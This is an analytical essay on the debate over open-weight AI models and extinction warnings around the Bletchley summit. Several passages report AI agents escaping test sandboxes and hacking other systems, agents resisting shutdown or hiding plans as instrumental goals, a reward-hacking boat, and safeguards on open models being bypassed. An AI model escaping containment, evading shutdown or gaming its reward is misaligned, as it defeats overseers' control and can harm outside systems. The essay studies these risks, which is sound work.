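A start-up that wants to build on someone else's model needs the weights, a licence that allows commercial use, and enough documentation to adapt the model. This saves it the large cost of training its own. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 series cost around $6 million in early 2024 prices, while Seger and colleagues estimated that anyone could run the largest model in the series on rented chips for about $4 an hour.

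One safety argument for having more developers, made in Annex A, is that a single flaw can spread through a market with few models. Something similar happened when security holes turned up in the Intel and ARM processors that most computers relied on. People can adapt open models more freely, so products built on them may differ more and fail in different ways. Kapoor and colleagues say only that this "may" happen, and it depends on users choosing a range of models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, described the open field in 2025 as far more crowded than the closed one, which had four substantial providers, but found adoption "brutally concentrated" on a few models. Newcomers who build on those models also depend on whichever company can afford to train the next one.

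Openness did bring in new competitors, though perhaps not the ones the signatories had in mind. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models lists four for 2023, all from Meta or Mistral, and four for February to August 2026, all from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind the leading closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

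Of the three mechanisms, entry by new developers has the weakest connection to safety. The statement asked for lower barriers for newcomers "focused on creating responsible AI", but newcomers' record on responsibility is poor. SaferAI, a non-profit group, gave an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, a set of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military or terrorist uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when the testers tried again a few times. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, describes safety standards across the industry as uneven.

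The Chinese lead does support the signatories' argument in another way. A British or American law against publishing weights would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, and attackers would ignore a ban on using those companies' models. Such a law might therefore deprive researchers and start-ups of domestic open models while doing little to keep capable ones away from criminals.

### How far the comparison with software goes

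The statement's argument for scrutiny is based on open source software, where strangers propose corrections and users receive them as updates. Attackers can read the code too, but on the whole, publishing it has helped defenders more.

Seger and colleagues accept this history but argue that it may not apply to highly capable AI models. They draw on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on what determines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The table lists the main considerations.

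| Consideration | Ordinary software | Highly capable AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find the flaw without publication? | Often, because flaws are easy to find | Less often, because weights reveal a good deal that is hard to learn otherwise |
| How hard is it to develop a fix? | Relatively easy | Often slow and expensive |
| Does the fix work? | Usually completely | Often only in part |
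| Does the fix reach users? | Easily, through automatic updates | Nobody can make people update a downloaded copy |

The main difference between a model and ordinary software is that nobody can read a model the way a programmer reads code. Its weights are billions of numbers, and a person who sees the model misbehave usually can't tell which ones are responsible. Seger and colleagues think outsiders are most useful for complex safety problems and less useful for simple bugs. If so, openness helps most with finding the faults that are hardest to fix.

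An ordinary software update protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, so people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version.

The comparison slightly overstates how reliably software gets fixed. Seger and colleagues note that users and developers of open source software usually fail to install fixes. They also call their conclusion about AI tentative, because the balance will vary with the model, its use and the parts that a developer releases. The software argument applies almost unchanged to the ordinary code around a model, such as the program that runs it.

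### What nobody can undo

The case against open release rests on the facts that a developer cannot recall published weights and that other people can remove the safeguards. British officials had set out both facts before the summit. Some safeguards are filters outside the model, and a user can run the model without them. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and AISI says people with the weights can often easily reverse this training. Giving a model a dangerous ability that it never had is harder because it takes suitable data, skill and computing power.

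A developer's own tests before release therefore can't fully show what the model will do afterwards. Seger and colleagues recommended that developers also assess what others could turn the model into. They did not call for closing all models. They thought open release had brought large net benefits so far, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they expected that some later models would be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially".

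The word "initially" matters because publishing a model cannot be undone, whereas a developer who wrongly keeps one closed loses some months of research and competition and can still publish later. When the danger is uncertain, this favours waiting or releasing the model in stages. The argument is much weaker, however, if somebody else is about to publish an equally capable model, because the danger then arrives whether or not the careful developer waits.

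### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step test for marginal risk, the danger that open release adds. For example, an open model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but this adds little risk if the same information is on the internet. The researchers applied the test to seven existing studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that some steps were missing or incomplete in six of them.

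They worked through the automated search for weaknesses in software as follows:

1. Name the threat. Individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to find weaknesses that they can exploit.
2. Establish the risk without open models. Attackers had long had free tools for this work, and one weakness is enough for them, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. List the existing defences. Organisations use several layers of protection, scan their own software, and pay outsiders who report faults.
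4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, because a company cannot easily tell an attacker looking for faults from a defender doing the same.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. They can use the same models, and have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
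6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But they found it "considerable" for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models were easy to tailor to a particular person, many ran on a laptop or phone, and there were already victims.

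By late 2026, the fourth and sixth steps of the hacking example look different. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes security fixes some time before users receive them, and each fix reveals the fault it repairs. With about $1,000 of computing for each of six Firefox releases, the model identified the faults from the fixes and built attacks that could read files on the computer of anyone who merely opened a web page. The result matters for the software analogy because publishing fixes openly has served defenders well, but here it gave an open-weight model its starting point. The experiment is also a good example of independent research, and it gives Mozilla a strong reason to deliver fixes faster.

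Real attackers are using such models too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency links the lower cost of attacks to hacking software that criminals combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It also found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Two months earlier, David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had warned that attackers could, for now, use AI more freely than defenders could, Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. If Chismon is right, the assumption about defenders in Kapoor and colleagues' sixth step no longer holds.

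It is still uncertain how much of this is *marginal* risk. The NCSC mentions API resellers, which shows that criminals also get access to closed models, and it does not separate open models from closed ones. Safeguards on closed models are far from perfect. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

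Still, imperfect safeguards are better than none. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in this result, but SaferAI and AISI found much the same weakness in other open models. Open models were also cheaper to use in AISI's tests, where a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. The marginal risk in hacking is probably no longer low, but nobody has measured it well.

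The test has a more general weakness in its choice of baseline. Suppose an attack costs £10,000, and each of ten successive open models makes it 10% cheaper than the last. Each release adds only a modest risk compared with its predecessor, but after all ten the attack costs about £3,500. An analyst who compares each model only with the previous one may approve every release without noticing that the cost has fallen by nearly two-thirds.

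*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with a baseline, and that a comparison on release day cannot show how much harm will follow once others have modified the model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has yet imagined. They also set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, so a low score on their test is no evidence against the extinction warnings.

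### The gap between open and closed models

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones determines how long defenders have to prepare. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and open models follow in June, banks and hospitals have about five months to fix their systems before anyone can use that ability without safeguards. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives several estimates of this lag. The table lists them beside those of AISI and Raschka.

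| Source | Ability | Date of estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 93 days (best Chinese model), 177 days (best American model) |

The estimates use different tests, so small differences between them mean little. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range. The gap in general ability shows no clear trend. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions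 they have seen, so the smaller figures may understate the gap. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Even a gap of eight months is short. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. By September, Fasano and colleagues were writing that openly available models with comparable skills in building attacks had arrived. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had argued in June that progress in open models left little point in debating whether to restrict closed ones. He is right that keeping a model closed only delays the spread of its abilities, but his conclusion goes too far, because those months allowed defenders to repair many faults.

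The November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report put the gap between open and closed models at less than a year and reported that this was changing the risks. Elizabeth Seger and Sayash Kapoor, who led the two papers that did most to set out the opposing cases, both contributed to the newest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts consider open-weight models particularly vulnerable to attempts to bypass their safeguards.

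### Why "open" and "closed" are too coarse

The joint statement's best-supported general claim is that proprietary control is not "the only path" to safety. Safeguards on closed models can be bypassed, some safety research requires access to model weights, and outsiders have found faults that developers missed or did not mention. The evidence is weaker for the claim that public access makes technology "safer, not more dangerous". This may be true of many models, but access to models that are good at hacking has helped attackers as well as researchers, and it is too early to say which effect is larger.

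Each part of a model has its own benefits and risks, though both claims treat openness as a single thing. Documentation about training data helps people look for bias or check test results, and is usually of little use to criminals. Weights are useful to both researchers and criminals. The typical "open" release of 2026 includes the weights but not the data, so it provides the part most open to misuse and withholds much of what outsiders need to scrutinize the model. A company could instead publish detailed documentation and test results while keeping its weights private. Most people would call that model closed, although this approach might do more for public accountability.

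Safety also depends on who gets access to a model and when. Mythos Preview was a closed model that many outside defenders could use. A developer can give auditors the weights months before releasing them publicly, or publish an older model while restricting its newest one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends more testing for more capable models, with the most thorough checks for any open release that surpasses the best closed models. Raschka's figures include no such release.

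A model's danger depends on more than how it compares with the frontier. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the newest edition, reports that 23% of the best-performing specialised AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and that more than three-fifths of those were fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. Many of these tools are very different from the general-purpose models discussed at the summit, so a rule that applied only to frontier AI could miss them.

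## The scientific objections to warnings of extinction

The joint statement does not mention extinction, so LeCun and Ng made their case against the warnings elsewhere. LeCun made most of his in a Financial Times interview in October 2023, shortly before the summit, in which he called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous". Ng wrote two letters on the subject in his newsletter, one in June and one for Halloween. Both men also suspected the motives of some people who issued warnings, but self-interest does not make a warning false.

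The claim LeCun and Ng had to refute was quite modest. When an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered "That's not inconceivable", as Digital Trends reported. To refute that answer, or Sunak's argument for precaution, LeCun and Ng needed to show that the probability of extinction was close to zero, or that nobody could say anything useful about it. Showing that extinction was unlikely would not be enough.

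### Planning and a model of the world

LeCun's most concrete objection was about what the AI of the day lacked. As an argument, it runs:

1. To take control from people, an AI system would have to understand how the world works and plan its actions.
2. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT could do neither.
3. Human-level intelligence required several more "conceptual breakthroughs", and nobody had a design for such a system.
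4. It was therefore "very premature" to debate existential risk.

LeCun had explained the second premise in September, when he told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023) that an LLM can retrieve a plan from its training and adapt it, which he considered closer to memory than to planning. He said that only systems for games such as Go, poker and Diplomacy could really plan. In his written evidence, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he added that a child readily learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, while domestic robots were still out of reach. The written evidence does not mention extinction, but he made that connection in the newspaper interview, where he compared regulating leading AI models to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them.

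Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the May statement, agreed with much of this. In July, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) listed a consistent internal model of the world and planning over long periods among the missing breakthroughs. LLMs of the time passed their input through a fixed number of layers before producing output, so they could not do extra processing on a hard problem. Russell doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to fix this.

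But he drew the opposite conclusion, because breakthroughs are so hard to predict. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example is hand-picked, though, and LeCun told the senators that AI researchers had repeatedly expected some new idea to produce human-level machines and had been wrong every time. Still, he admitted in his written evidence that the success of LLMs had surprised him too.

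Yoshua Bengio also accepted that AI systems were still missing pieces. His June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman AI. LeCun suggested "a decade or two" for human-level assistants and added that the number might be wrong. These ranges overlap so much that the two can't have disagreed mainly about dates. LeCun seems to have thought ten years was plenty of time, while Bengio thought governments and researchers might need all of it.

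Bengio had already answered a version of the jet analogy, in which nobody could have written airline safety rules before the Wright brothers. He replied that monitoring, audits, licences and tests of dangerous abilities don't depend on the exact design of a system. The analogy also weakens LeCun's own claim to the newspaper that advanced systems would be "under our control", because if nobody in 2023 could know what those systems would look like, he could not know that they would be controllable.

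Three years later, the second premise is false for software. AI agents, models that use tools and act over many steps, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, an agent has to divide up the job, write and run code, find what fails and change its approach. Some of this may still be recall of similar projects, but revising a plan after a failed test is more than retrieval. LeCun did tell the senators that AI would probably learn to plan within a decade, through systems "very different" from those of 2023. Agents that can plan software work arrived within three years, and they are built on LLMs.

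LeCun still thinks LLMs are a dead end. He left Meta to develop "world models" at his own start-up, AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). But he has narrowed one claim, saying at an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI reproduces the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

That is a big exception, because banks, hospitals and power grids run on software. Bengio argued in 2023 that an AI system could be dangerous without beating people at everything, since one that had mastered language but not robotics could still manipulate people or pay them to act for it. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 did not need to control a robot to turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, though LeCun may well be right that robots need a different kind of AI.

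### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

Besides citing the limits of current AI, LeCun argued that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," and pointed out that Albert Einstein was neither rich nor powerful. He told the newspaper there was "no question" that machines would become smarter than people, and he found this exciting. He thought people feared it because films like *The Terminator* had taught them that intelligent machines would seize power.

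LeCun (2019) argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that evolution gave living things a survival instinct, which leads to the impulse to dominate others. AI did not evolve, so in his view it has no such instinct and would seek power only if somebody built it to.

The difference between intelligence and ambition is real but offers only limited reassurance. Perrigo, who interviewed LeCun for TIME in January 2024, objected that the people with an urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun replied that the urge has no correlation with intelligence. Both can be right. If somebody gives one AI system a goal of survival and expansion, the placidity of thousands of others is little protection. Bengio asked how anyone could be sure that nobody would do this.

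Bengio and Russell's main reply was that an AI system could become dangerous without any desire to dominate. Suppose a company tells a very capable agent to maximise the profits of an online shop. The agent can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. Getting more money and computing power would also help, as would hiding its plans from anyone who would stop them. Researchers call these instrumental goals, because they are useful for almost any other goal. Bengio compared the possible result to what people have done to other species. More than 900 have gone extinct in the last 500 years, and people often caused this without meaning to.

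Jeffrey Ding, another witness at LeCun's Senate hearing, described an AI system that was supposed to steer a boat through a course as fast as possible. Its programmers had specified the rewards badly, and the system learned to score points by crashing the boat, although nobody had built it to crash and it had no instinct to do so. The example shows that a system can pursue the wrong goal, but it does not show that a more capable system would resist correction.

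Russell also answered the point about evolution. LLMs learn by imitating text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as persuading, selling or courting, so a model might pick up something like those purposes without having evolved. He cited an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and urged a journalist at length to leave his wife. The example shows that a machine that did not evolve can behave as if it had human motives, but it is weak evidence of a lasting goal, since a model can imitate infatuation in one conversation and drop it in the next.

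LeCun proposed giving AI systems "moral character", the way people make laws to govern human behaviour. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* noted that Anthropic was already trying something similar with a written constitution for its chatbot, Claude. In the Senate, LeCun described future "objective-driven" systems that would plan their answers to satisfy constraints and guardrails, and said they would be more controllable than LLMs.

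Bengio used the same comparison with law to argue the opposite. He observed that societies have spent centuries writing rules for people and companies, and companies still find loopholes all the time. He thought a system much more capable than its makers would find more of them. A machine that plans towards an objective might also acquire instrumental goals, even without a drive to dominate, so its safety depends on whether the guardrails hold. LeCun thought engineers would manage this, while Bengio called it an open research problem.

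### Finding and fixing the faults in time

LeCun was also confident because people test products and repair them. He told the senators that Meta staff preparing LLaMA 2 had removed the most toxic material from the training data, and that a separate group had spent thousands of hours trying to make the model produce dangerous content. Meta then gave the model to friendly hackers at a conference, fixed what they found and offered rewards to anyone who reported further weaknesses. He said that earlier open models had been available for three years and that the harm "has not materialized so far".

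He drew the same lesson from social networks. Companies had not predicted some of the side effects, but they had developed countermeasures against election interference, terrorist propaganda and other abuses, and many of these used AI. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, doubted that testing the original Facebook would have revealed its possible effects on users' mental health, and said he did not know "how you fully test everything on the front end".

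Both men were discussing harms that a society survives. A company can correct a product that spreads misinformation, even if it does so late. Correcting faults after they appear fails if the first serious one causes extinction, so the experience with social networks is of little use in judging that risk. It is more relevant to the many lesser disasters that might serve as a warning.

In his FAQ, Bengio responded to the bluntest form of the argument, "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", by saying that people can be greedy or mistaken, or may knowingly take a terrible risk. In 1945 American scientists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test despite some uncertainty about whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Bengio also did not trust an off-switch, because software is easy to copy and people who depend on a system may refuse to turn it off.

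He returned to the subject at a Senate forum in December. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, noted that removing LLaMA 2's protections against misuse had taken little effort and only a few hundred dollars. LeCun's argument from correction is therefore weakest for open-weight models, which he favoured. Bengio wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to prove them safe before full training and release, as drug companies must do for a new medicine.

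In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a discussion of a proposal to halt the training of the most powerful models, LeCun supported regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development. This distinction makes sense if a system can do harm only after its release.

Events in 2026 have made that assumption harder to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. When LeCun was asked about rogue agents two months earlier, he blamed leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test software, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. The title is LeCun's opinion of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

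A leak in the sandbox explains how an agent could get out, but not why it did. If an agent breaks into another system because doing so helps with its task, it has shown the behaviour that Russell and Bengio described, on a small scale and without any wish to rule. LeCun can fairly reply that the companies noticed, and that building better sandboxes is an ordinary engineering problem. The incidents fall far short of humanity losing control of AI, but they show that an AI system can do harm outside the laboratory before it becomes a product.

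*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun remains unmoved by the warnings. In Seoul, LeCun said that developers can adjust LLMs so that they don't give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building a jet. He added that AI improves gradually, field by field, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule people.

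This last point is probably his strongest, and Bengio partly accepted it in advance. In 2023 Bengio wrote that people and institutions could adapt if AI progressed slowly enough, and that a sudden jump in ability worried him most. Progress since then can support either view. AI systems went from little planning to day-long programming tasks in three years, which is gradual for an engineer who tests each new model but fast for a parliament.

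### Ng's complaint that the warnings were vague

Ng objected mainly to the standard of argument behind the warnings. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote in June that he did not understand how AI could cause extinction, but that he respected Hinton and Bengio and would speak to people who thought it might. By the end of October he had spoken to such people, who told him that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that AI might drive people to extinction inadvertently, as people had done to other species. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng (2023) called these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He thought they amounted to "it could happen", and compared disproving them to proving that radio signals from Earth will never lead aliens here to destroy us.

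He was right that people who warn of a danger should explain how it would happen. Some of those giving the warnings acknowledged some of the difficulty. Russell told senators that nobody knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only systems that posed an existential risk. Bengio conceded in December that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory.

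The comparison with aliens is unfair, though, because companies were spending billions of dollars to build machines that could outperform people, and nobody was making a similar effort to attract hostile aliens. Bengio also distinguished unlikely scenarios from uncertain ones. He argued that if a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, the sensible response is to work on the details.

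After the Senate forum where Bengio presented his statement, Ng tried to persuade ChatGPT to "kill us all" and failed, as Thubron recounts in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*. Bengio would have predicted this result, since he had written in June that ChatGPT was not yet dangerous because it was not smarter than people. The test was evidence about the chatbots of 2023, and few of the people Ng was criticising thought those chatbots could end the world.

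Bengio's FAQ had meanwhile divided "it could happen" into four statements, and asked experts to give each a probability:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a price that a medium-sized company can afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
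- **D:** if A is true and so is B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

All four assume that society and regulation do not change. The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

| Assumption | A | B | C | D | Risk of catastrophe |
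|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is probably far off | 20% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Superhuman AI is probably near | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 1.7% |
| It is near, but never becomes misaligned | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.9% |
| It is near, but defences almost always work | 90% | 10% | 10% | 99.9% | 0.02% |

The agents of 2026 are evidence about A and a good reason to move from the first row towards the second, where the risk is more than four times as high. They are much weaker evidence about C and D, so a person who has always trusted the defences can accept everything that has happened in software and stay in the bottom row. This is roughly LeCun's position now. Greater capability has greatly weakened the objection that dangerous AI is far off, but it doesn't prove that such AI would be uncontrollable.

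The third row shows how much the risk would fall if the argument about dominance were right and no AI system ever developed a dangerous goal of its own. In this example, it would fall only by about half, because people would still have dangerous goals.

Ng could object that the product of four guesses is itself a guess, and he would be right. Bengio's "catastrophe" also includes disasters well short of extinction, such as the collapse of democracy. The formula is mainly useful for showing where two people disagree.

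### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

The last objection, made by people who study the harms of existing AI, was that talk of extinction drew attention away from those harms. This can be right even if the warnings are true. In a comment that Ng cited in his June letter, the linguist Emily Bender listed discrimination, surveillance, data theft, exploitation of workers and pollution of the information ecosystem. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called much of the extinction debate "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (AI Now Institute, *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, 2023).

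Their reasons were very different from LeCun's. He expected AI to bring a second Renaissance and told senators that it was "really the solution" to harmful content online, whereas Bender thought that AI was already doing serious damage. Ng's letter listed her criticism alongside an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen in praise of AI. These critics all thought the extinction warnings were wrong, which made it harder to see how much they disagreed about other things.

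The essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the fast.ai website the day after the May statement, took a position between these two. It conceded that recent progress might have made a rogue AI more likely, but called other risks just as important and "much more urgent", because a "rogue human" using AI could do the same harm much sooner.

Bengio replied that nobody ignores future sea-level rise just because climate change is already causing droughts. He argued that audits, tests and oversight would help with both present and future harms, and that publicity about extinction was doing more for AI regulation than any earlier campaign. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, disputes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

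Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

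Participants in each experiment read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how much impact they would have.

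The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings, with p-values in brackets, adjusted for the large number of tests. A low p-value means a difference this big would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
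| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In the first experiment, both worries increased. The only result that fits the distraction theory is a fall of 0.42 in worry about immediate harm in the second experiment. That fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

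This is good evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which a frightening story about the future makes readers forget the present. But it has two important limits. Participants saw five headlines once, which is very different from months of news coverage, and they could rate one danger highly without rating another lower.

Ng's version of the objection was that regulators might spend their limited time on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons when they could be writing rules on privacy, transparency and competition. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not government agendas, so their results do not test his claim. To test it, researchers would have to compare how ministers, committees and funders divided their time and money before and after the warnings.

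There is also some evidence that the warnings do not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They find that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If so, the warnings never distracted the public much, but people who want action on extreme risks might do better to talk about everyday risks.

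The Bletchley summit offers evidence for both sides. The government focused it on extreme risks, as critics had feared. But without concern about those risks, Sunak might not have held a summit on AI at all, or announced an institute that would also test models for bias.

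## The charge that the warnings served large AI companies

LeCun and Ng thought the extinction warnings were wrong, and in the last days of October 2023 they also argued that large companies stood to profit from them. They were alleging regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* had already made this charge the day after the May statement appeared, accusing the industry leaders who had signed it of proposing measures that "would further cement their power". But LeCun and Ng were two of the best-known researchers in the field, and they made the charge in the week of the summit.

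### The exchange before the summit

The charge began with an exchange on X on Sunday 29 October. Max Tegmark, a physicist who had campaigned for a pause in AI development, thanked Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for realising that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". In a reply that DailyAI reproduces, LeCun wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting to capture the regulation of AI.

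LeCun made a milder accusation against the worried scientists. He told Tegmark that "You, Geoff, and Yoshua", meaning Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio, were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open research. The Decoder's account of the post listed Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, where LeCun had named Amodei, and described the post as aimed at Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell. LeCun did count Russell among the few academics who opposed open development, but he was addressing Tegmark.

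LeCun added that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, the result would be a real catastrophe, in which "a small number of companies will control AI". NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* quotes this part of the post.

Ng's interview with the Australian Financial Review came out the next day. He said that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", which lobbyists then used as a weapon. He said that two bad ideas, that AI could make people extinct and that governments should impose burdensome licensing, had together produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023). Ng had taught Altman at Stanford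 but declined to discuss Altman's motives, saying "I can't read his mind" (Hogg, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, 2023).

Many readers thought Ng had accused the companies of lying. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* puts "lying" in quotation marks as his word. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) has the milder "inflating" in its headline and "lying" in the summary underneath. Neither outlet quotes a sentence from Ng that contains the word. The difference matters because an executive can create fear without lying, by talking up a danger he believes in. Ng's accusation is still harsh, since he said the companies were creating fear *because* they disliked competition. In his Halloween letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he wrote that many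 people who shared the worry were sincere, while others had "a significant financial incentive to spread fear". He listed the latter as individuals who earn speaking fees, non-profit groups that raise funds and legislators who attract campaign contributions, and he mentioned corporate lobbyists separately.

LeCun, who had accused three chief executives of attempting regulatory capture, joked on 31 October that "at least *one* Big Tech company", his own, was publishing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". He then added that lying was "a big word that I haven't used" and that he thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", VentureBeat reports. He thought these leaders were mistaken and had a superiority complex, which made them believe that they could be trusted with powerful AI and the public could not. He had called this attitude "incredibly arrogant" in an earlier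 attack on calls for regulation, according to The Decoder.

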